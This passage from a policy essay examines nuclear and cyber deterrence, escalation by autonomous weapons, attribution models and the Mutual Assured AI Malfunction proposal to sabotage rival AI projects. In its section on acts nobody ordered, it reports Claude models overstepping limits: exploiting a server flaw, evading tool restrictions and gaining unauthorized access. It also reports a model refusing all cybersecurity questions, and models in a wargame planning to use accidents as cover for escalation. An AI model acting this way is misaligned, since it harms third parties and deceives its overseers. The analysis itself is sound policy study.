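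The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period. The second learned that the rival had such a weapon to use against them. The third was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis |
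|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9% did in the second. No team with only a weakness used them, though these teams should have been the most likely to strike if fear of losing the arsenal led to early nuclear use. In their plans, no teams gave fear of a cyberattack as their reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players with only a weakness, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

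The weakness also led several teams to plan to let lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch their weapons, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the rival about this order. This made the threshold clear, but a commander who mistook a technical fault for an attack could have started a nuclear war.

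Teams were also very willing to attack the rival's command system. In the second crisis, 82% of those with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92% of those that also had a weakness. A little over 30% of the teams without the weapon still wrote one into their plans. Of the 43 teams whose written plans included disabling the rival's nuclear forces, 20 relied on a cyberattack alone, 19 combined one with other attacks such as air strikes, and only 4 included no cyberattack.

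Many players explained that they had chosen the cyberattack because it was a "less escalatory option". This is the most relevant result for inadvertent escalation, because the attack targeted the system that a nuclear-armed enemy would need to retaliate. The players thought it was mild partly because it was covert, but a real opponent that discovered it might not have considered it mild.

The game could not show how a rival would react, because no team played that role and each crisis lasted one move. Players read about their weakness on a briefing card, but officials in a real crisis would have to interpret a suspicious program or a blank screen. The results are good evidence against a simple version of crisis instability, but the game did not test the misinterpreted warning that Acton describes. The researchers also did not vary what either country had said about its nuclear threshold,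 so the game cannot show whether a vague doctrine makes mistakes more or less likely.

The groups were also fairly small. If they were about equal in size, 21% and 11% would be about six teams and three teams. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon far more powerful than most real ones would be, and gave the two countries equal forces. A weaker state facing a much larger nuclear arsenal might have been more afraid.

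A later set of crisis games, run as a randomized trial in early 2023, varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. This fits the earlier finding that doubt about a technology does not by itself make people reckless, but the players were judging a rival's general capability rather than an attack on their own warning systems.

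### The case for leaving adversaries in doubt

Doubt about a threshold may also keep adversaries away from command systems. A planner who does not know which satellites serve nuclear forces has some reason to leave them all alone. Kroenig and Massa (2021) suggest in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* that China may keep nuclear and conventional missiles together partly because an enemy that wants to avoid nuclear war may then spare both.

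A published list of protected systems could weaken deterrence by making any system it omitted look safe to attack. The government might have to omit a commercial satellite that serves as a backup for carrying nuclear orders, because listing it would reveal that role. The list would also help an enemy planning a nuclear strike choose its first targets. The Pentagon's 2018 list partly avoided these problems because it was open-ended.

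Kroenig and Massa also think critics exaggerate the danger of a mistake. A state that fears for its nuclear forces can hide its mobile missiles, negotiate, surrender or retaliate with conventional weapons, rather than fire its nuclear weapons before they are destroyed. Firing first at a country that can still retaliate would invite the destruction the state hoped to avoid. There may also be no time to fire first. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometers per hour covers 100 kilometers in six minutes, and in that time a government would have to identify it, decide and launch.

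They add that nuclear-armed states have lived with entanglement for decades. Soviet fighters shot down American reconnaissance versions of nuclear bombers during the Cold War, and India used nuclear-capable aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999. Neither led to the use of nuclear weapons. In 1991 the US-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's command system, and Iraq still did not use its chemical weapons.

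These objections are strong against the idea that frightened leaders would quickly launch a nuclear attack, but weaker against the idea of gradual escalation. Kroenig and Massa say a threatened state would prefer options such as nuclear alerts and veiled nuclear threats, but Acton thinks these steps make later nuclear use more likely. Kroenig and Massa's timing argument applies to a bomber, but not to software that may sit in a network for months. The extra time could help investigators find an innocent explanation, but it also lets suspicion build during a war.

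The historical cases are only partly comparable. None involved a serious attack on a nuclear-armed state's command system, and Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought the kind of large war that would test the theory. A closer case came in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. American and Ukrainian officials disagreed about whether the radar was helping Russia fight the war. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it had other radars and little reason to expect a nuclear strike from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons.

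The claim that doubt protects command systems is also in tension with the claim that the danger of a mistake is small. Fear will keep an adversary from attacking a satellite only if the adversary thinks an attack might lead to nuclear war. Kroenig and Massa recognize this problem and conclude that if other states would not use nuclear weapons after attacks on systems with two roles, an American threat to do so may not be credible either. They recommend that Washington reconsider the threat. Deliberate vagueness therefore works best if adversaries overestimate the risk of nuclear retaliation. If they estimate the risk correctly, any protection that vagueness provides comes from a real chance of nuclear war.

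The protection is also likely to be uneven. Matteucci (2021), in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, thinks the 2018 threat might deter severe and openly hostile attacks, but considers it too blunt for intrusions whose source and purpose are unclear. Eliason and Lynch, in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm*, find that nuclear weapons by themselves do not appear to deter cyberattacks, though they may limit how far a conflict escalates afterwards. The danger of misunderstanding is greatest with network intrusions, because a spy who enters a ground station's network may never consider the nuclear risk, whereas someone planning a missile attack on a satellite could hardly overlook it.

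### Evidence that could decide the question

War plans would be the best evidence of whether doubt protects command systems or mainly causes mistakes. If it protects them, planners would likely remove a satellite from their target lists when they are unsure whether it serves nuclear forces. If it mainly causes mistakes, they would likely leave the satellite on the list, having assumed it was a conventional target or never asked. Acton's account of Chinese, Russian and American planning, written nearly two years after the 2018 review, gives some support for the second possibility, since all three countries were still preparing to attack systems with both nuclear and conventional roles. But a leader might reject such a plan in a real war, and governments rarely release the records that would show why planners chose a target.

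Investigators could also use intrusions that governments have already discovered to compare how often foreign intelligence services enter nuclear forces' networks and equally valuable, equally well-defended conventional ones. Fewer intrusions into the nuclear networks would suggest restraint, although the most skillful intruders would be missing from the data.

Researchers could test the question more directly by changing the wargame. One team would choose targets in a conventional war without knowing which ones also served nuclear forces. The opposing team would see only the symptoms, such as a lost signal or an unfamiliar program, and would have to decide what they meant. Some pairs of teams would play with no declared nuclear threshold, some with a vague threat like the American one, and some with a published list of protected systems.

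If uncertainty about the threshold deters attackers, the vague threat should reduce attacks on all command systems, while the list should shift attacks to the systems it leaves out. If uncertainty causes mistakes, the vague threat should barely change the number of attacks but make the defending teams respond more severely.

Such an experiment could detect a change in attacks with far fewer teams than a change in nuclear use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 50% in the share of teams that attack a command system, researchers would need about 40 attacking teams under each doctrine. To have the same chance of detecting a drop in nuclear use from 20% to 10%, they would need about 200 defending teams under each doctrine, or 600 in all. That is more than five times as many teams as Schneider and colleagues recruited, not counting the attacking teams.

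## Attacks and retaliation by autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a weapon or software agent that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act, but an autonomous system can cross a threshold when nobody has decided to act against the other side. This is a problem for clear threats as well as vague ones, because a threat of punishment works only by changing someone's decision.

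Suppose a navy sends a swarm of drones to watch a strait, with orders to disable any radar that guides weapons against them. The software mistakes a coastal early-warning radar for a weapons radar, and several drones crash into it. The admiral in command never considered attacking the early-warning system, so there was no such decision for a threat to deter. A threat could have influenced only earlier decisions, such as whether to send the swarm and how much freedom to give it.

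If a third country hijacks a drone swarm and steers it into a radar, retaliating against the swarm's owner punishes a government that did not order the attack and rewards the hijacker. If the drones were built from commercial parts and launched from an unmarked boat, the wreckage may not show which of several countries sent them. Russia faced neither problem after the 2025 drone attack on its bombers, because people had planned the operation and Ukraine claimed responsibility for it.

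### Acts that nobody ordered

In small cases, AI models have already acted on government websites without being told to. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) covers unintended actions by Anthropic's Claude models during the company's tests and internal work. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reported that the models had sent police a false tip and filed visa forms.

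Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal. No government would threaten war over a false tip. But an agency that found an outsider running commands on its server could not have known from the intrusion alone that nobody had ordered it.

The owner may not know about the act either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The company found three cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only after discovering in August that its search had missed some records. Until then, Anthropic could have denied that intrusion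 in good faith.

State bodies run such agents too. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of a model called Claude Mythos 5 while it had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

These cases don't show how often a military system would misbehave, and the models in the hacking tests ran without the safeguards that released versions have. But the cases do make "nobody ordered it" a plausible explanation for an attack, and a system's owner could offer that explanation whether or not it was true.

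### Three rules for the defender

Nuclear powers use words such as "attack" and "aggression" to describe what would trigger a response. These words suggest intent, but the powers do not specify whether an autonomous system's act would count if nobody ordered it. A defender could punish the system's owner regardless of intent, punish only intended acts, or decide case by case.

An example shows what each rule encourages. Suppose the owner would lose 12 if the defender retaliated and gain 3 from a deliberate attack disguised as a malfunction. The owner could also spend 0.1 a year on safer controls, which would reduce the yearly chance of a real malfunction from 2% to 1%. The defender cannot tell real malfunctions from fake ones, so it is equally likely to accept either excuse. Suppose it accepts the excuse 80% of the time if it punishes only intended acts, and 50% of the time if it decides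 case by case.

| Rule | Chance of punishment | Disguised attack | Safer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish the owner regardless of intent | 100% | Does not pay (gains 3, costs 12) | Worth buying (save 0.12) |
| Punish only intended acts | 20% | Pays (gains 3, costs 2.4) | Not worth buying (save 0.024) |
| Decide case by case | 50% | Does not pay (gains 3, costs 6) | Not worth buying (save 0.06) |

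Punishing the owner regardless of intent looks best in the table, because owners gain nothing by blaming the machine and are punished for carelessness. President Kennedy applied a rule of this kind in October 1962, when his warning against missile launches from Cuba made no exception for accidents. But under this rule every real malfunction leads to retaliation against a government that did not attack. A government that expects punishment whatever it says has little reason to admit the accident or help limit the damage, and some reason to prepare for war. The rule also gives a hijacker a reliable way to make two other countries fight.

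The rule may not be believable for the most severe responses either. An adversary could reasonably doubt that a president would use nuclear weapons over what both governments knew was an accident. Sanctions or a demand for compensation would be much easier to believe.

A defender that punishes only intended acts avoids a war over a software fault, but it gives the system's owner a reason to blame the machine, because admitting incompetence harms a government much less than admitting aggression. The owner also has a reason to prepare the excuse in advance by giving its systems loose orders and keeping few records, since investigators could use a detailed log to prove that an officer chose the target. Systems run this way would also malfunction more often.

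Deciding case by case is closest to how NATO treats cyberattacks. It lets a government forgive an ally's error and punish a rival's, and it gives an innocent owner a reason to call quickly and share its records. But other governments learn from each excuse the defender accepts, much as they do from unpunished attacks. The defender could encourage owners to keep records by treating missing ones as a sign of intent. Even then, an innocent government may refuse to share military records because they reveal how its weapon works, and a guilty one may forge them.

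### When the defender does not know who attacked

All three rules assume that the defender knows whose machine it was. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who has to guess. Several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. Unless the signal is that everything looks normal, the defender may retaliate against one or more suspects.

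An attacker receives some private gain from attacking and loses 1 if it suffers retaliation. The defender receives a benefit *y* from retaliating, but pays 1 if the target is innocent. If *b* is the probability that a suspect is guilty, the defender retaliates when

*y > 1 − b*

A defender with a *y* of 0.25, for example, retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and each has happened. In a false alarm, it perceives an attack when there is none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to enter its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate an attack. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. Stuxnet, a malicious program, damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while engineers there blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.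 In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military networks. The Pentagon attributed the intrusions to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where they seemed to originate.

The model's main result is that one aggressive suspect encourages the others to attack. Suppose that evidence pointing to country B appears after 80% of B's attacks and 20% of country A's. If the two countries attack equally often, this evidence makes B 80% likely to be guilty, so a defender that requires 75% certainty retaliates. If A starts attacking four times as often, the same evidence makes B only 50% likely to be guilty, so the defender does not retaliate. B can now attack more safely, although neither its methods nor the defender's technology has changed.

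If B takes advantage of this by attacking more, evidence pointing to A also becomes less conclusive, so A faces less retaliation too. The effect is limited because B becomes more suspect as it attacks more. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always settles at a single outcome. They also show that aggressive countries are attractive to impersonate. US officials said that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

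The model does not include autonomous machines, but an attack by a machine that nobody ordered to attack resembles a false alarm, because in both cases the defender sees evidence of an attack that no government chose to make. Suppose that one in ten incidents involving a country's drones is a malfunction. A defender that punishes only deliberate attacks is then 90% sure that an incident was deliberate, and it retaliates. If malfunctions become nine times as common while deliberate attacks do not, the defender is only 50% sure and does nothing. In the model, fewer false alarms never weaken deterrence and usually strengthen it. A defender should therefore want its rivals' machines to be reliable, because real malfunctions make it easier for a rival to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

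Better evidence can also weaken deterrence. In one example, the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. It then learns to recognize code that only North Korea uses, and can find this code in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, the evidence now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates only one-third of the time. North Korea's probability of attacking rises from one-quarter to one-third. Something similar could happen if investigators learned to recover the commands that officers send to drones. Finding a command would prove intent, but investigators who found none might too readily conclude that the drone had acted on its own.

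### What this implies for leaving the response open

A government that leaves its response open chooses it only after an attack, when it can no longer prevent that attack. It then weighs only the benefit of punishing the right party against the risk of punishing the wrong one. If it commits in advance, it can also consider the attacks that the commitment would prevent. In the model, when the defender can make such a commitment, no attacker becomes more likely to attack, and attackers usually become less likely to.

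The best commitment can include giving up some retaliation. In another example with one attacker, the evidence may be absent, weak or strong. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either weak or strong evidence. With the best commitment, it never retaliates after weak evidence but does so three-quarters of the time after strong evidence. Attacking then raises the attacker's risk of punishment by 25 percentage points, compared with about 17 without the commitment, because the defender retaliates more often after strong evidence. Giving up retaliation after weak evidence does not weaken deterrence, since that evidence is equally likely whether or not someone attacked.

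An attack that passes through servers in a country is weak evidence against its government. This counts against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's 2010 proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory, whether or not they approved it. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. They add in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that focusing on China and Russia alone tempts other adversaries to be bolder.

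Leaving the response unspecified also keeps mild options available, which can hurt the defender. In the model, gaining a more destructive way to retaliate always helps the defender, but gaining a weaker one can hurt it. A defender that is unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the weaker weapon to limit the harm of retaliating against the wrong party, and attackers can foresee this. The defender may therefore do better to rule out the mild response in advance.

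Baliga and colleagues see some support here for the spirit of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, but their result assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it were certain who attacked. That may not hold for nuclear weapons, since a president might not want to use them even with perfect evidence. The model also leaves out the possibility that the guilty party might retaliate in turn. They also acknowledge that it omits the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal.

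Vagueness about the standard of proof is easier to defend. If a government announced exactly what evidence would bring retaliation, an attacker could try to leave slightly less. Vagueness about capabilities can help too. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, find cases in which a defender that cannot reliably attribute attacks benefits from sending unclear signals about its ability to retaliate. Neither point justifies leaving attackers unsure whether strong evidence would bring a serious response.

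### Retaliation without a human decision

A government can make a commitment harder to abandon by giving the decision to a person or machine that will not reconsider it. The Soviet Union partly did this during the Cold War with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in *Out of the Loop*. Once officials switched it on, a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the system detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership and, if there was none, transferred launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

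In Dead Hand, a person still made the last decision. Schwartz and Horowitz consider what would happen if a computer made it. Unlike a leader, a computer does not factor in the risk that a nuclear war would destroy its own country unless its programmers include it. Switching on an automated launch system is therefore an extreme way for leaders to commit themselves in advance, which Schwartz and Horowitz compare to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

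The Soviet Dead Hand system was defensive, since it was meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear strike killed the leadership. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) are more worried about offensive uses. For example, Russia could invade Estonia and threaten automated nuclear retaliation if NATO came to its defense. Other writers, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own version of Dead Hand to deter a nuclear attack.

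The British survey about an invasion of Estonia also tested automation. Some respondents read that Russia had made an explicit nuclear threat and automated its execution, while others read an explicit threat without automation. The sample of members of Parliament and both samples of the public gave some evidence that automation made the threat more credible, more effective or both, though Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The advantage of explicit threats over vague ones was more consistent, so a state could gain some credibility by making its threats explicit, even without automating them.

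Automation also had drawbacks for the state making the threat. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favor higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. The public also thought an automated system was more likely than a non-automated one to cause accidental nuclear use, though members of Parliament did not. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of accidental use could discourage a leader from building such a system but could also make the threat more frightening.

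Respondents could take it as given that the threat was automated, but a real foreign government would find this hard to confirm. It would have to wonder whether the system was on and whether the leader had kept a hidden way to stop it. Leaders have strong reasons to keep one and to deny having it. Inspectors could settle the question only by examining the software and communications of a nuclear arsenal, which no state is likely to allow.

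Automation makes the commitment trap worse. A president who regrets a threat can back down and accept the damage to the country's reputation, but a machine without an override retaliates anyway. In the earlier illustration, the overall chance of nuclear use without a threat was 0.5%. A machine that always retaliated would reduce that risk only if it cut the chance of an attack below 0.5%. Even if it prevented every attack, a 0.5% chance of a false alarm would leave the overall risk unchanged. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they warn that other states may be tempted to build them.

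### A machine needs a defined trigger

Automated retaliation also conflicts with deliberate vagueness. A president can wait for an attack before deciding whether the circumstances are extreme, but a programmer has to specify in advance what the system should detect. This was relatively easy for Dead Hand, because a nuclear explosion produces radiation, shock waves and a change in air pressure. No sensor can measure whether a cyberattack on a power grid is "significant" or "strategic". The programmer would have to choose something measurable instead, such as the loss of contact with three warning satellites within an hour, which a solar storm might also cause.

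A government could announce that it has an autonomous retaliation system but keep secret the conditions that trigger it. This would come close to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", because the danger would remain even if the leader wanted peace. It would also make mistakes more dangerous, because an adversary that crossed the hidden line by accident could not prevent retaliation by explaining the error.

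In the hidden-line model, the defender always retaliated once an attack reached the line. A president might not, but an automated system would, if it detected the attack correctly. The line would also stay in one place until someone changed the program. An adversary that carried out a small attack without punishment would therefore learn more about which attacks were safe than it could from one decision by a president. So a secret trigger could lose its deterrent value against small attacks while remaining just as dangerous for larger ones.

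A government could instead ask a language model to judge whether circumstances were extreme. This would avoid the need to write a precise rule, but the model's responses would still amount to a threshold. Officials could estimate that threshold by testing the model on thousands of invented crises. A spy with a copy could do the same, so an adversary might know the threshold better than the leader did. The leader would also have given up the freedom to decide after an attack, which is the main benefit of vague wording.

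### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

A tournament described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of how language models handle such judgments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each of the 329 turns, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

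Nuclear-level actions, which include alerts and threats as well as strikes, rarely made the other side retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 such actions whose aftermath could be observed. At the threshold of tactical nuclear use, the share was 18%. The few successes came from players that had already shown they would follow through. No player chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

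These figures are weak evidence about states. The 268 actions came from 21 games among three models, so they are far from independent. The players had no citizens to protect, and some of their instructions described a leader who was unpredictable or tolerant of risk. The 25% figure also measures what happened during a crisis, while a declaratory policy is supposed to prevent the crisis. Showing that nuclear actions themselves failed to restrain opponents would require comparing that figure with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions.

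Human players were much more cautious in a different wargame, run by Schneider and colleagues, in which 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis. In Payne's tournament, each model crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in at least 64% of its games. The difference is partly due to design, because the human teams made one move in each crisis, while some of the AI games lasted 40 turns.

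The tournament is more informative about acts that nobody ordered. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In two of the three cases in which a player reached full-scale nuclear war, an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Some models planned to exploit the accident. In one case, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably. In another, Claude expected its own accident to provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A government whose drones exceeded their orders could likewise let an enemy believe that it had intended the attack, instead of blaming the drones.

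The models' thresholds also varied with the situation. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. But a government that had tested the model only without deadlines would have judged it cautious, and would have discovered otherwise only during a crisis that had one.

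## Threats to protect or to stop AI projects

Competition over AI has led to proposals for two kinds of threat. A government can threaten to punish anyone who steals or sabotages its country's AI systems, or it can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before that project makes the rival dominant. These threats could easily conflict, because a government that carried out the second, for example with a cyberattack on a data center, would be doing what the first is meant to prevent.

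### A short public warning and a longer secret policy

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for protecting American AI systems. The team, from the security company Irregular, the research organization RAND and several other bodies, interviewed senior figures in AI and security, then held a workshop where 14 participants scored possible priorities. The ten they rated most important included a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems.

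A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are among the main things to protect, because a thief who copies them gets a model that may have cost billions of dollars to develop. The strategy would also cover attacks on AI infrastructure, tampering with supply chains and coercion of AI companies' staff.

Gekker and colleagues want the government to write a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials and a concise public statement that is "deliberately less specific". They argue that rigid public commitments could limit the government's options or cause escalation, especially when an attacker disputes responsibility. Secrecy would also protect intelligence sources. But they think clear red lines can change an adversary's behavior, so they favor vagueness mainly about the response. In his 1996 warning, Perry similarly named chemical attack as the trigger but did not say what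 the United States would do.

Threats such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences are easier to believe than nuclear retaliation because a president could carry them out at much lower risk, but they may not be severe enough to deter a rival. If stolen model weights were worth $5 billion to a rival and sanctions would cost it $8 billion, the threat would deter the rival only if it thought the chance of sanctions was above 62.5%. A vague statement also lets the rival assume that the sanctions would be lighter.

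Saying nothing also has a drawback, because adversaries may expect no consequences for stealing from private companies that the government has never promised to defend. The government might then retaliate after a serious theft and risk escalation without having had any chance to prevent the theft.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that a public statement could reveal which targets are valuable and vulnerable. This risk seems small for the best-known AI companies, which foreign intelligence services already target. It is greater for an obscure supplier that many of those companies depend on. The government could reduce the risk by naming classes of asset, such as model weights, instead of particular companies. The government would still have to decide whether to cover data centers abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that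 adversaries seeking to harm rivals may take more interest in data centers.

No government appears to have published such a posture. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) still urged Washington to treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. A government could have adopted the classified policy without telling anyone, but the policy cannot deter an adversary that does not know about it.

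US agencies have recommended a form of denial. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). They named six Chinese companies and advised American ones to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). Anthropic had apologized in June for a similar practice, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

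Distillation would be a difficult case for a vague threat against "theft". A developer that distills another developer's model never takes the weights and may use the same access as any customer, so it could reasonably think the threat did not apply.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed the best-known threat against a rival's AI project. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

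Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state tries to use it to dominate others, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, because they could lose everything. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its rivals as well.

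They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

- spying, to learn what the rival is doing and what to target;
- covert sabotage, such as having insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run;
- open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply;
- physical attacks on data centers;
- wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI.

They also propose ways to make this less dangerous. States would explain the ladder to each other in advance, build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary consumer services. States would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them. Later, inspections could replace some of the spying.

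Most steps on the escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are deterrence by denial, because sabotage makes the project less likely to succeed, but wider hostilities are deterrence by punishment. MAIM also differs from nuclear retaliation in timing, since the sabotage has to come before the feared harm.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the argument to three premises: that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that it will sabotage American projects to prevent this, and that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Someone could believe this will happen without thinking it the safest path, or the reverse. Either way, both governments need some idea of how far a project can go before it provokes sabotage.

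### What would trigger sabotage

Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor governments have defined exactly when a project becomes a bid for dominance. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, say states' AI red lines are unclear. They suggest that a lead of several months could become a massive strategic advantage and prompt strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. The length of a lead would be a poor trigger by itself, because the United States already leads. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China only about six months behind as of 2025.

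A government could instead set a limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Large data centers are hard to hide, and a rival can estimate their capacity from their size, power use and chip purchases. But the rival cannot tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service.

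Algorithmic progress also makes any fixed compute limit obsolete, because it lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. To keep forbidding the same capability, a government would have to cut its limit by a factor of 36 within two years.

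A trigger based on measured capability would not become obsolete in the same way, because it depends on what a model can do and not on how the developer built it. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. Developers themselves have trouble predicting such capabilities. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis notes that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its initial training, as developers refine it and give it new tools. Getting better at programming probably also makes a model better at AI research, even if nobody intended that.

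A foreign government can easily test only the models that a company has released, and even those tests can mislead. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, critics complained that the model refused all questions related to cybersecurity and passed users to weaker models. A foreign analyst who asked such questions would have been testing the weaker models.

Hendrycks and colleagues' preferred example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Hendrycks has described it as involving thousands of AIs. This is closest to what rivals would fear, since it could turn a small lead into a large one. But a data center doing automated research may look the same from a satellite as one running customer services. The difference is whether people or AIs choose the experiments, which a rival could learn only from spies, intercepted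 messages or inspections.

The transition to automated research could also be gradual, with no identifiable start date. Researchers might at first approve every experiment an AI proposes, then only the expensive ones, and finally just read a weekly summary. If AI systems also became more efficient, the same research would need fewer chips and be easier to hide.

| Possible trigger | What a rival could observe | Effect of algorithmic progress |
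|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Data centers, power use and chip purchases, but not what the chips are doing | Makes a fixed limit obsolete within a year or two |
| Measured capability | Released models, sometimes with restricted abilities, but not internal ones | The limit keeps its meaning, but developers can reach it with less equipment |
| Automated AI research | Very little without spies or inspections | The definition keeps its meaning, but the research becomes easier to hide |

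Abecassis would set the limits earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of compute in data centers. A rival could observe these more easily, and a developer would still be far from superintelligence when it reached them. But such limits would also restrict harmless uses of AI, and governments would have to keep lowering them as algorithms improved. Abecassis accepts delaying some benefits because he wants to prevent advanced AI altogether, whereas MAIM is meant to restrain only the most threatening projects.

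### Whether the line has to be precise

Critics of MAIM object that it lacks the clear trigger that nuclear deterrence has. Wildeford and Delaney write that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, but if the United States approaches superintelligence gradually, China has no obvious point at which to act. Abecassis likewise argues that a developer can advance in steps too small to justify sabotage.

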